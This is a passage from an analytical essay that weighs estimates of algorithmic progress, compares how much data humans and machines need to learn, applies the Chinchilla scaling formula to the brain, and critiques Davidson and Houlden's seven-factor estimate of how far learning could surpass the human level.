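The highest figures come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability, Scher listed the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the computation needed for that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, while Scher's judgement-weighted average was about 60-fold.

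Most of these lines rest on fewer than eight models, so they are very noisy. The yearly fall ranges from a factor of about 2 on the slowest line to about 30,000 on the fastest. Grok 4 and GPT-5 show how a rate can get so high, since a fivefold saving in one month would compound to a factor of more than 200 million if it continued for a year. Scher's median is fairly robust. It stayed at 16 after he removed two models that a critic suspected of driving the result, while the average fell to 44. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true factor would be between 2 and 200.

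The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing ability with little compute. They can use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation does save compute for the later developer, but these savings don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Scher's data also include post-training, while the 3-times estimate covers only pre-training and ends in 2023.

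Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The Price of Progress*, another 2025 study, found that algorithms improved by about 3 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these similar numbers measure different things, because *The Price of Progress* measured the computation needed to run a model, not to train one.

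Anson Ho, the first author of both the 3-times and the 6-times studies, now guesses that software improves by about 10 times a year once post-training is included. He gives an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and warns that his answer might change from one day to the next. In Epoch AI's newsletter he also explains why such a high rate puzzles him. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that.

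### Gains that grow with scale

The 3-times estimate implies that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, replaced its modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same score.

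Most components saved less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted 21.7, so that method can exaggerate the combined effect. With published estimates for advances the team didn't test, such as better data, the total came to about 76, far short of 22,000.

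The team found much of the missing progress when they varied the size of the training runs. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. The team extended this trend to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as typical for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. At only 1e16 FLOP, the total could be as low as 20.

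If this is right, some of what looks like steady invention is the result of larger budgets. Suppose a new design saves a factor of 2 at today's budget, 4 at ten times the budget and 8 at a hundred times. If a company adopts it and then multiplies its budget by ten every two years, the design's advantage over the old one will double every two years, even if the company's researchers invent nothing else.

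The measured rate also depends on which old design is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, an efficiency technique. These models improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they don't improve relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size, because they are always about twice as efficient as those.

The evidence for this comes from small experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 1e17 FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage at large budgets. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 they set out to explain, and they suggest that better data or many small inventions could explain the rest.

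Patel and Han tested the role of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 1e19 FLOP. Over the six years, better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Switching from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 reduced it by a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year.

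They give several reasons why their figure is lower than 3 times a year. Many improvements may show up only in larger models, their tests were fairly easy, and they didn't study text written by AI or by paid experts. They also argue that many better recipes made very large training runs possible by stopping them from breaking down, and that saving computation was not the recipes' main contribution.

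### How long four orders of magnitude would take

The number of years needed to close a gap is its size in OOMs divided by the OOMs that software gains each year. A rate of 10 times a year is one OOM a year, so it closes a four-OOM gap in four years. The table applies the measured rates to Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for ASARA and to both ends of their range.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 6 OOMs |
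|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 10 years | 20 years | 31 years |
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 6.2 years | 12 years | 19 years |
| 3 times (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 13 years |
| 6 times (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 16 times (Scher's median) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times (Scher's weighted average) | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 3.4 years |

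These years are counted from when a company trains ASARA, not from today, and they assume that research continues at its recent pace. Automated researchers might go much faster, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on whether they would. Davidson and Houlden instead count one OOM as one year of recent AI progress, which includes growth in physical computation as well as better software. For training efficiency alone, they assume a doubling every six months, which would close a gap of four OOMs in about 6.6 years.

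The faster rates may not apply to a company trying to build something new. Once ASARA exists, it can serve as the teacher for other models, so catch-up rates are a reasonable guide to how quickly others could reproduce it with less computation, which would be a downward gain. Distillation does much less for an upward gain, because copying a teacher doesn't make the student better than the teacher. It is also debatable whether a distilled model has closed the gap with people, because its total leaves out the teacher's training, though the human figure of 1e24 FLOP also leaves out the learning of a person's teachers.

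The slower rates could also be too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which hardware stays fixed. Every rate in the table except Patel and Han's comes from a period when budgets were growing rapidly, by a factor of about 4.1 a year for notable models, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If many gains appear only as budgets grow, they would stop when the growth stopped. Fixed hardware could also make new ideas harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, concludes that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and confirm the most important past advances.

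All the rates also depend on test scores. Developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it equally good at real work, and test questions can leak into the training text. Either would make software seem to improve faster than it does.

Past gains may also have come from sources that run out. Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment come from the same web crawl, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock of text can improve it only so far. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Another invention of that size could close much of the gap at once, but we can't reliably predict when it will come from an average over eleven years that contained one such invention.

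## Comparing how much data humans and machines need

Public comparisons of human and machine learning usually count data, because words are easier to count than a brain's operations. In his essay *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), also released as the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and 200 trillion is a million times, so the gap is roughly five to six orders of magnitude. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) estimates a gap of five orders of magnitude, based on 100 million words for a person and ten trillion for a model.

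Patel concludes that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way than today's models. Samuel Knoche disagrees in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong. He thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that known methods could close much of the rest if developers used more computation on each example.

### Counting what a child sees

A child also learns by seeing, hearing and touching, so counting only words may understate how much data the child receives. Knoche estimates the visual data in bits. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second. He multiplies by only 1.2 for the second eye, since both eyes see much the same scene. That gives 12 million bits per second, or 2.4e15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a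 child is awake before the age of 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6e14 bits, so by this estimate the child receives 15 times as much data as the machine.

Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. The two estimates differ by several orders of magnitude because most of what the eye sends is repetition. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the writer Gwern's website, gives the example of someone sitting in a room and staring at a screen. The eye keeps sending bits, but almost all of them are predictable. The essay reports that attempts to measure the information in an image usually give a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At 300 tokens an image and one new image per second, 18 years of waking life would come to about 110 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

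| What the comparison counts | Person | Frontier model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, to adulthood | 200 million | 10 to 200 trillion | Model uses 4.7 to 6 OOMs more |
| All the senses, in tokens, to adulthood | about 100 billion | 10 to 200 trillion | Model uses 2 to 3.3 OOMs more |
| Signals from the eyes, in bits, to age 12 | 2.4e15 | 1.6e14 | Person uses 1.2 OOMs more |

The intelligence of blind people is a reason to distrust the last row. Steven Byrnes, who thinks the brain learns from far less data than current networks do, recalls that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, although he hasn't checked the figure. People blind from birth get none of that data, yet he and Patel both observe that they are about as intelligent as everyone else. If losing 99% of the bits makes so little difference, the number of bits can't be what makes people capable. Neither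 of them cites a study, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* reports a more mixed picture, in which deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks but often have a normal ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

The senses may still be important. A blind child handles objects, moves through rooms and hears things fall, and a modest amount of such experience may teach most of what vision would have taught. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. That argument is weaker, because signs are language just as spoken words are, and a child in a signing family may see a great many of them.

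Children might also get better data than machines do. Ganguli points out that nobody would teach a child by reading out random sentences from the internet and revealing the next word each time. Adults choose what to teach and in what order, and children run small experiments of their own. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer. But children's choices don't look very efficient. They will watch the same video hundreds of times, as *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes, and they explore a new game largely at random. In a competition, the BabyLM challenge, researchers tried giving language models text in an order designed for teaching, and Knoche reports that it helped little.

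### Experienced adults and untrained networks

A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league after studying the equivalent of 18 years of human games and then playing 13,300 years' worth against itself. Knoche counters that a new player already knows a lot about objects, space and opponents, while the program starts with random connections.

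A fair test would have to start both learners from nothing. Pandey and colleagues (2023) came close by raising newborn chicks in chambers where they saw a single object. They recreated the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick would have seen, and trained networks from scratch on the recordings. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. In this case the chicks did not need much less data than the networks, though recognising one object is much simpler than learning a language or a profession.

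Researchers can also make a person's prior experience less useful. Dubey and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game and removed the cues that people rely on. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, disguised the ladders, made similar things look different, and turned the picture on its side so that gravity seemed to pull the wrong way. When they hid all the main object cues at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. Many players said they had resorted to memorising moves. A learning program playing a smaller version of the game was largely unaffected, except when similar things no longer looked alike, because it had never used the other cues.

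A slowdown from 2 minutes to 20 is one order of magnitude. The experiment probably understates the value of prior knowledge, because the players still knew how to see, how to use the controls and that objects still exist when out of view. It also doesn't separate what people inherit from what they learn. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, so people learn it from the few hundred million words and years of looking around that the comparison already counts.

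Prior knowledge can make a machine learn quickly too. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) built notions of objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, and it learned Atari-style games from nearly as little play as people need. Byrnes replied that the program was not a deep neural network, so its performance doesn't show how well such networks learn. Its success still suggests that some of the human advantage comes from what people know before they play.

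It is harder to say how much of that knowledge evolution supplied. The genome is too small to hold a trained network, so Patel thinks evolution supplied something more like the training settings and the goals of learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued on Patel's podcast that the goals mattered more. Evidence from machines supports this for one drive, curiosity. Programs rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations do much better at games where points are rare, and one of them, Agent57, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common Atari test. A drive like that might take very little DNA to specify and still change what a child learns from each hour of experience.

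Patel's best reply to the charge of unfairness is to compare people and models that already have an education. A programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to pick up a new programming language, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for each new skill, even though the model has already read trillions of words. In the practice stage of training, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. Evolution and childhood can't explain this difference, because by then the model has had its own education.

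Knoche answers that trained models do learn quickly from material they are given in a conversation. Given one example of an unfamiliar notation, or the manual for unfamiliar software, a frontier model can often use it correctly straight away. But the model relies on having that material in its context, and its parameters are unchanged when the conversation ends. Patel is describing skills that developers want to build in permanently. Both observations are correct, and together they suggest that current methods are much worse at storing new skills than at using instructions the model has just read.

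### Learning from two hours of play

Video games allow a cleaner measurement, because researchers can limit exactly how long a program plays. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by acting and receiving rewards. The simplest versions learn only from the moves they make. EfficientZero V2 (Wang and colleagues, 2024) also learns a model that predicts what each action will lead to. Before it acts, it tries promising actions inside that model. It also revisits its old games as the model improves, so it learns from the same experience more than once.

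The standard test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 1 is the human score, EfficientZero V2 averages 2.43, with a median of 1.29. It beats the human score on 15 of the 26 games. A few very large wins raise the average. On Asterix, for example, it scores 62,000 points against the human score of 8,500. It also fails badly on some games, scoring 100 points on Private Eye, where the human score is about 70,000. On nine of the games, no deep-learning program in the comparison matches the human score. Those games mostly involve long exploration with few rewards, where it helps to know in advance what a door or a clue is for.

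Dreamer 4 (Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to Minecraft, where finding diamonds takes thousands of correct decisions. The program learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recordings, then practised only inside that simulation. It went on to find diamonds in the real game, and did substantially better than earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. However, Minecraft is far simpler than the world in which people learn.

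ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, tests how quickly an already trained system works out something new. It scores machines by comparing how many actions they take with how many people take. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in September on the set-up the foundation treats as like-for-like. The best score in March was about 0.5%. Both people and machines have already learned from other data before they play, so the test avoids Knoche's complaint about untrained networks. But the score doesn't count Astra's earlier training data, so a high score would be compatible with a gap of five or six OOMs in total data.

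The two camps come closest to naming a decisive experiment when they discuss driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel argues that even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, Tesla and Waymo have needed three to four OOMs more data. That is about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, 3.6 OOMs more than the 93,000 hours a 16-year-old has been awake. By the same calculation, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are only 1.9 OOMs more. Road miles are a rough proxy for training data, since Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

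Knoche attributes much of this to the small computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while a brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's lessons with Waymo's whole training set. But he argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has tried it at that scale. Two years would still be far more than 30 hours, although his system would start without a teenager's years of earlier experience.

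### What unlimited parameters could save

Larger models learn more from each word, but Patel argues that size alone would not close the gap between models and humans. He puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, so models are much smaller than the brain if a synapse is worth about one parameter. Yet he claims that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about ten, which follows from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

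They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, including one called Chinchilla. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. The formula, which Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, take as their starting point, is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

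L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third for too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so with fixed compute, a developer can use 1% more parameters by using 1% less data. The extra parameters shrink the second term, the model-size penalty, by 0.34%, and the lost data raises the third term, the data penalty, by 0.28%. At the best split these changes cancel, so the model-size penalty is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data penalty.

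Suppose the data penalty is 0.100, so the model-size penalty is 0.082. Unlimited parameters would remove the 0.082. To return to the original loss, the developer could then use less data until the data penalty had risen to 0.182, or 1.82 times its old value. The data penalty grows only as the 0.28 power of the reduction in data, so the reduction is:

1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

The saving is the same for a small model or a large one, because A, B and E all drop out. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the formula from the same experiments and got somewhat different exponents, which lower the saving to a factor of about 7. With either set of exponents, making the model infinitely large would close less than one of the five or six orders of magnitude between humans and machines.

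This assumes that the developer started from the best split, but AI companies usually choose smaller models and more text. Patel and Han reported ratios of data to parameters up to 100 times the best ratio for the training budget. At that extreme, the model is ten times too small and the dataset ten times too large, so the model-size penalty is 3.4 times the data penalty. The same steps then give 4.4^(1/0.28), or about a 200-fold saving in data. Patel's factor of ten therefore understates how much data larger models could save some developers, but 200 is only 2.3 OOMs, which leaves about three of the five or six.

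The formula describes one family of networks that learn in one way, usually reading each text once. It can't show how much data another learning algorithm would need, since a better algorithm could have a smaller B or a larger β. Patel makes the same point when he says that people are on a different curve. The formula also describes ordinary models poorly when text is scarce. It implies that going from 400 million tokens to 100 million should hurt large and small models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the shortage hurt the larger ones more. If that holds at scale, the ninefold figure overstates how much data a developer can save just by adding parameters.

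### Training on little text with ample computation

Until recently, companies had little reason to use data sparingly, because new text was easy to get. But *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute for pre-training grows fourfold. Several teams have therefore asked how well a model can do with very little text and almost unlimited computation, which is closer to a child's situation.

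The easiest method is to train the model on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text. After that, the benefit faded quickly. With too many passes, a model starts to memorise its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Kim and colleagues trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of text, about as much as Patel's adult has heard and read. With the usual method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then made the penalty on large connection strengths, which discourages memorising, up to 30 times stronger than usual, and larger models always did better. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They project that this combination, with unlimited computation,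 would match the best result of the usual method with 5.17 times less data. The best group they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, needed 3.75 times less data.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further, training models of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They saved copies of a model at many points during training, had each copy learn partly from the one before it, and combined the copies' predictions. After 960 passes over the text in total, the combined copies predicted new text as well as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much text. On three simple tests of knowledge and common sense, their average score was what a standard model would reach with 16 times as much.

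More computation doesn't automatically produce these gains. Baron and colleagues found that an earlier training recipe, limited to 100 million tokens, reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 1e19 FLOP and did worse with more. By adjusting the settings to the size of each run and combining several models, they reached 3.27 at 1e19 FLOP and just under 3.20 with ten times as much computation.

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to build the best language model from 10 million or 100 million words, about what a child hears. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary models trained on this much text often get worse beyond a certain size. The paper's model passes the text through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without more parameters to memorise with. Trained on 100 million words, it beat a strong comparable model from the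 2025 competition on every test. These results only compare small models with each other, so they don't show that any of them has learned what a child learns from the same number of words.

A model can also write extra text for training. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn one document into another on a related subject, then used it to expand the original collection. New models trained on the mixture achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have given.

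So the savings researchers have measured are around one OOM, mostly on small models and small collections of text. Knoche may be right that several such methods would add up, but many of them work the same way, by preventing memorisation, so we shouldn't simply multiply their savings. One OOM is a good part of the fair gap if that gap is two or three OOMs, as it is if we count sensory data, but leaves most of it unexplained if it is five or six.

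### From data to computation

A five-OOM gap in data doesn't imply a five-OOM gap in computation. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens needs 6e24 FLOP. Suppose a better learner needs only 1 billion tokens but has 100 trillion parameters. It uses 10,000 times less data but needs 6e23 FLOP, which is only ten times less computation. If it has to read those tokens ten times, it needs as much computation as the first model.

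We can do the same calculation for the brain. Dividing the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime by 200 million words gives 5e15 FLOP per word. OpenAI hasn't said how much text it used to train GPT-5, but if it used 10 trillion tokens, the low end of Patel's range, the model's 1e26 FLOP came to about 1e13 per token. The brain would then have done 500 times as much computation per word, which is why a gap of 4.7 OOMs in data comes with a gap of only 2 in computation. The comparison is crude because much of the brain's work during those years went into seeing and moving, but it shows that learning from relatively few words doesn't imply using little computation.

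Byrnes gives an example based on AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If a later version needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and imagined the other 39,999,900, its data efficiency would improve by 5.6 orders of magnitude, but it would still have to work through 40 million games. Byrnes says he would still regard the 40 million as important for understanding how the program learns.

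Language models can already be trained on less data by using more computation. When Mandal and colleagues made 960 passes over 100 million tokens, training their models took about 1e21 FLOP. Training a single model of the same size on one pass over 12.9 times as much text would have taken about 1.4e19 FLOP. They therefore used about 74 times as much computation to reduce the data needed by a factor of 12.9. A company that has plenty of text and wants to save computation would use more data instead.

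Some discoveries save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on abstract patterns from simple computer-generated grids before they gave it any text. It then reached a given level on real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a model that had first read ten times as many tokens of web text. Knoche expects easy improvements like this to run out, after which developers will mostly have to use more computation to save data. He doubts that anyone could train human-level AI with less than about a thousand times the computation of the best consumer graphics chip. Byrnes guesses that a single chip would be enough, mainly because he thinks the brain does little computation, and only to a small extent because it needs little data.

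## Estimating how far learning could improve beyond the human level

Davidson and Houlden had no general learner better than the human brain to measure, so they listed seven ways learning could become more efficient than it is in people, guessed a range for the gain from each, and multiplied the guesses together.

| Source of improvement | Why there may be room above the brain | Gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
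| Amount of data | A lifetime holds too few experiences to train so many synapses | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| Relevance of data | Experts spend at most a third of their time learning their own field | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Quality of data | Most teaching falls far short of the best possible | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Physical constraints | Signals cross the brain slowly, and a synapse can respond only to what happens near it | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
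| Variation between people | Some people are much cleverer than others, so better brains are possible | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Learning algorithm | Evolution searched blindly, and its result had to fit in the genome | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Coordination | People share ideas through language, but copies of an AI could share their internal states | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| All seven multiplied | | about 7,000 to 90 trillion times | 4 to 14 |

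### Where the ranges come from

Some of the ranges come from short calculations. The factor of 3 for relevance compares a machine that studies 24 hours a day with a person who studies for eight, and counting the time that experts once spent on poetry or history could raise it to 10. Part of this gain comes from learning less, so a machine that skipped history would match the expert at AI research but would not know everything the expert knows.

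The factor of 10 for variation between people comes from a rough estimate that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime would add about 30 IQ points. A brain 100 points cleverer would then be equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or 10 times the computation. We can't use IQ tests to check a figure that far above the normal range.

The other ranges are closer to pure guesses. Davidson explained how he got them in the comments on the version he and Houlden posted on LessWrong. He asked various people how learning could improve on the brain and by how much, then had others review the answers. He added the range for the learning algorithm after a reviewer pointed out that further fundamental improvements were possible. He said this range essentially covered everything else and was especially ungrounded.

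One commenter asked why better data could give a 300-fold improvement but not a 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold one, since the known limits of physics hardly constrain the answer. Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty is much wider than the paper's range. He still thought the guesses were somewhat informative, because his interviews could have turned up no large improvements but turned up several. This is a reasonable argument that learning could improve beyond the human level, but a much weaker one about how far, because the people he interviewed had no measured example to compare their guesses with. Davidson also thought that a week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially, which suggests that little work had gone into it.

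*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reasoner, can be used to define the greatest possible data efficiency. But AIXI has unlimited computation, so it doesn't show the least computation a learner needs.

It is also unclear whether AI systems would reach the limit even if the estimate is right. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the best intelligence possible with a given amount of computation from the best a neural network could achieve with it, which may be far lower. Davidson and Houlden's range covers any kind of software, and they suggest, for example, that AI could write knowledge directly into a program instead of learning it. Automated researchers that only improved neural networks might therefore stop well short of the limit.

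### How twelve became fourteen

The paper originally gave the product of the seven factors as 4 to 12 orders of magnitude. A reader added the upper ends of the ranges (5 + 1 + 2.5 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1) and got 14, and Davidson corrected the sum.

The correction did not change the forecast. Davidson and Houlden had already lowered the top of the range from 12 OOMs to 10, because 12 seemed extremely high and they suspected that some of the gains overlapped. Keeping the top at 10 after the correction increased their cut from two OOMs to four, and they gave no new argument for the larger cut. The reader was less troubled by the high end, since the question is what arbitrarily advanced technology could do.

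The number thirteen also comes from the wrong sum. In the first version of its research note, Forethought used the range of 4 to 12 without the cut. It added the five OOMs between the projected GPT-6 and human learning to get 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. The correct sum would have given a midpoint of 14.

### The brain as an undertrained network

The amount of data is by far the largest of the seven factors. Its estimate is based on the Chinchilla results, which suggest that training a language model makes the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 1e14 synapses as parameters and assume that a person takes in one data point per second. Over thirty years, a person would take in about 1e9 data points, or one for every 100,000 synapses. Reaching 20 per synapse would take about 63 million years. Animals don't live that long, so the brain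 may have so little data per synapse because of a biological limit, not because that ratio is good for learning.

The Chinchilla formula from the previous section gives the size of the possible saving. With 1e14 parameters and 1e9 data points, the two penalties are:

Model-size penalty: 406.4/(1e14)^0.34 ≈ 0.007

Data penalty: 410.7/(1e9)^0.28 ≈ 1.240

Nearly all of the total, 1.247, comes from the shortage of data. A much smaller model could therefore reach the same loss if it had somewhat more data. At the cheapest split, the model-size penalty is 0.82 times the data penalty, so the two become 0.563 and 0.684. Solving for the parameters and the data gives:

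N = (406.4/0.563)^(1/0.34) ≈ 2.5e8 parameters

D = (410.7/0.684)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8e9 data points

Training takes 6 × N × D, or about 1.3e19 FLOP. The same rule gives 6e23 FLOP for the brain, close to the usual estimate of 1e24. The saving is a factor of about 47,000, or 4.7 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden estimate from a graph that the saving is slightly over five OOMs, then report 4.5 from a more careful calculation by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated in 2024 also give about 4.7, so the result doesn't depend on which version of the formula one uses.

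If the formula described brains, a language model with 250 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens would be as capable as an adult human. Such a model would be about a sixth of the size of the largest GPT-2, from 2019, and training it would take about as much computation as the largest runs in Patel and Han's experiments. It could write passable sentences but could not do research, or most other things that people do. So the brain is almost certainly not on the Chinchilla curve, and we can't use the formula to work out how much computation a better-balanced brain would save.

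Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain might be completely different, and their range for this factor goes down to 10 times. Evidence that people learn more from each example than language models do suggests that the low end of the range is likelier. Suppose that each data point teaches a brain as much as 1,000 data points teach one of the networks in the formula, and that a smaller brain-like learner would have the same advantage. The data penalty is then much lower, so the brain can shrink less before the loss rises. Davidson and Houlden did not make this calculation, but it uses their formula.

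| What one data point is worth to the brain | Cheapest learner with the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| As much as to the networks | 2.5e8 parameters, 8e9 data points | 4.7 OOMs |
| 1,000 times as much | 7e10 parameters, 7e9 data points | 2.3 OOMs |
| 100,000 times as much | 2e12 parameters, 5e9 data points | 0.9 OOMs |

A learner that gets a lot out of little data is not very short of data. If we take the five-OOM gap in word counts at face value, the brain's shortage of data makes it use only about 10 times as much computation as it would with ample data, which is the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. It is therefore hard to believe both that people are 100,000 times as data-efficient as machines and that the brain uses 100,000 times as much computation as it needs.

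The compute saving also falls if a lifetime contains more than one data point per second. With 100 billion data points, roughly the previous section's estimate for all of a person's senses, the model that needs the least compute to reach the same loss would use 5e22 FLOP. That is only about 20 times less than the 1e24 FLOP of a human lifetime.

These calculations still assume that a brain's learning follows a formula of the same shape, with the same exponents, and nobody has measured whether it does. The basic idea is plausible, since an animal with a short life may well need more synapses than would be best if computation were the only constraint. But a gain of one or two orders of magnitude fits the other evidence better than a gain of five.

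### What the seven ranges add up to

Davidson and Houlden multiply their low guesses for all seven factors to get the bottom of the range, and their high guesses to get the top. The product would reach either end only if the factors were all as low or all as high as they think possible. If the factors are independent, some will usually be high while others are low, so the product will tend towards the middle of the range.

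If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the total averages about 8.9 OOMs, with a standard deviation of 1.4. It falls between about 6.6 and 11.2 nine times out of ten, and almost never near 4 or 14. This calculation, too, is not in the paper. Davidson and Houlden's simulation instead gives every distance between its lower and upper bounds the same probability, so the extremes come up as often as the middle.

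The average total is 8.9, and about 90% of the totals are above 7, the middle of the range that Davidson and Houlden use after their cut. If the seven ranges are right, the factors are independent and the gains don't overlap, the limit is probably higher than Davidson and Houlden estimate.

However, about two-thirds of the variance comes from the amount of data. If we fix that factor at 10 times and leave the other six as they are, the range becomes 4 to 10 OOMs, with an average of 7. This matches the range after the authors' cut, but it rests on the assumption that the brain is much less short of data than the Chinchilla formula implies, and doesn't depend on the gains overlapping. If they do overlap, the estimate should be lower still.

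The factors are probably not fully independent either. The same authors chose all the ranges, based partly on the same kind of interviews. If their sources were too optimistic about how much better data could be, they may have been too optimistic about algorithms as well. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so the real uncertainty is larger than a standard deviation of 1.4.

### Gains that overlap

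Several of the seven gains seem to overlap. A learner that studies only relevant, well-chosen material learns more from each data point, so a shortage of data limits it less. Brains can change a synapse only in response to nearby activity. This is listed as a physical constraint, but removing it would mean using a better learning algorithm. Some people may also be cleverer than others partly because their learning algorithms are better.

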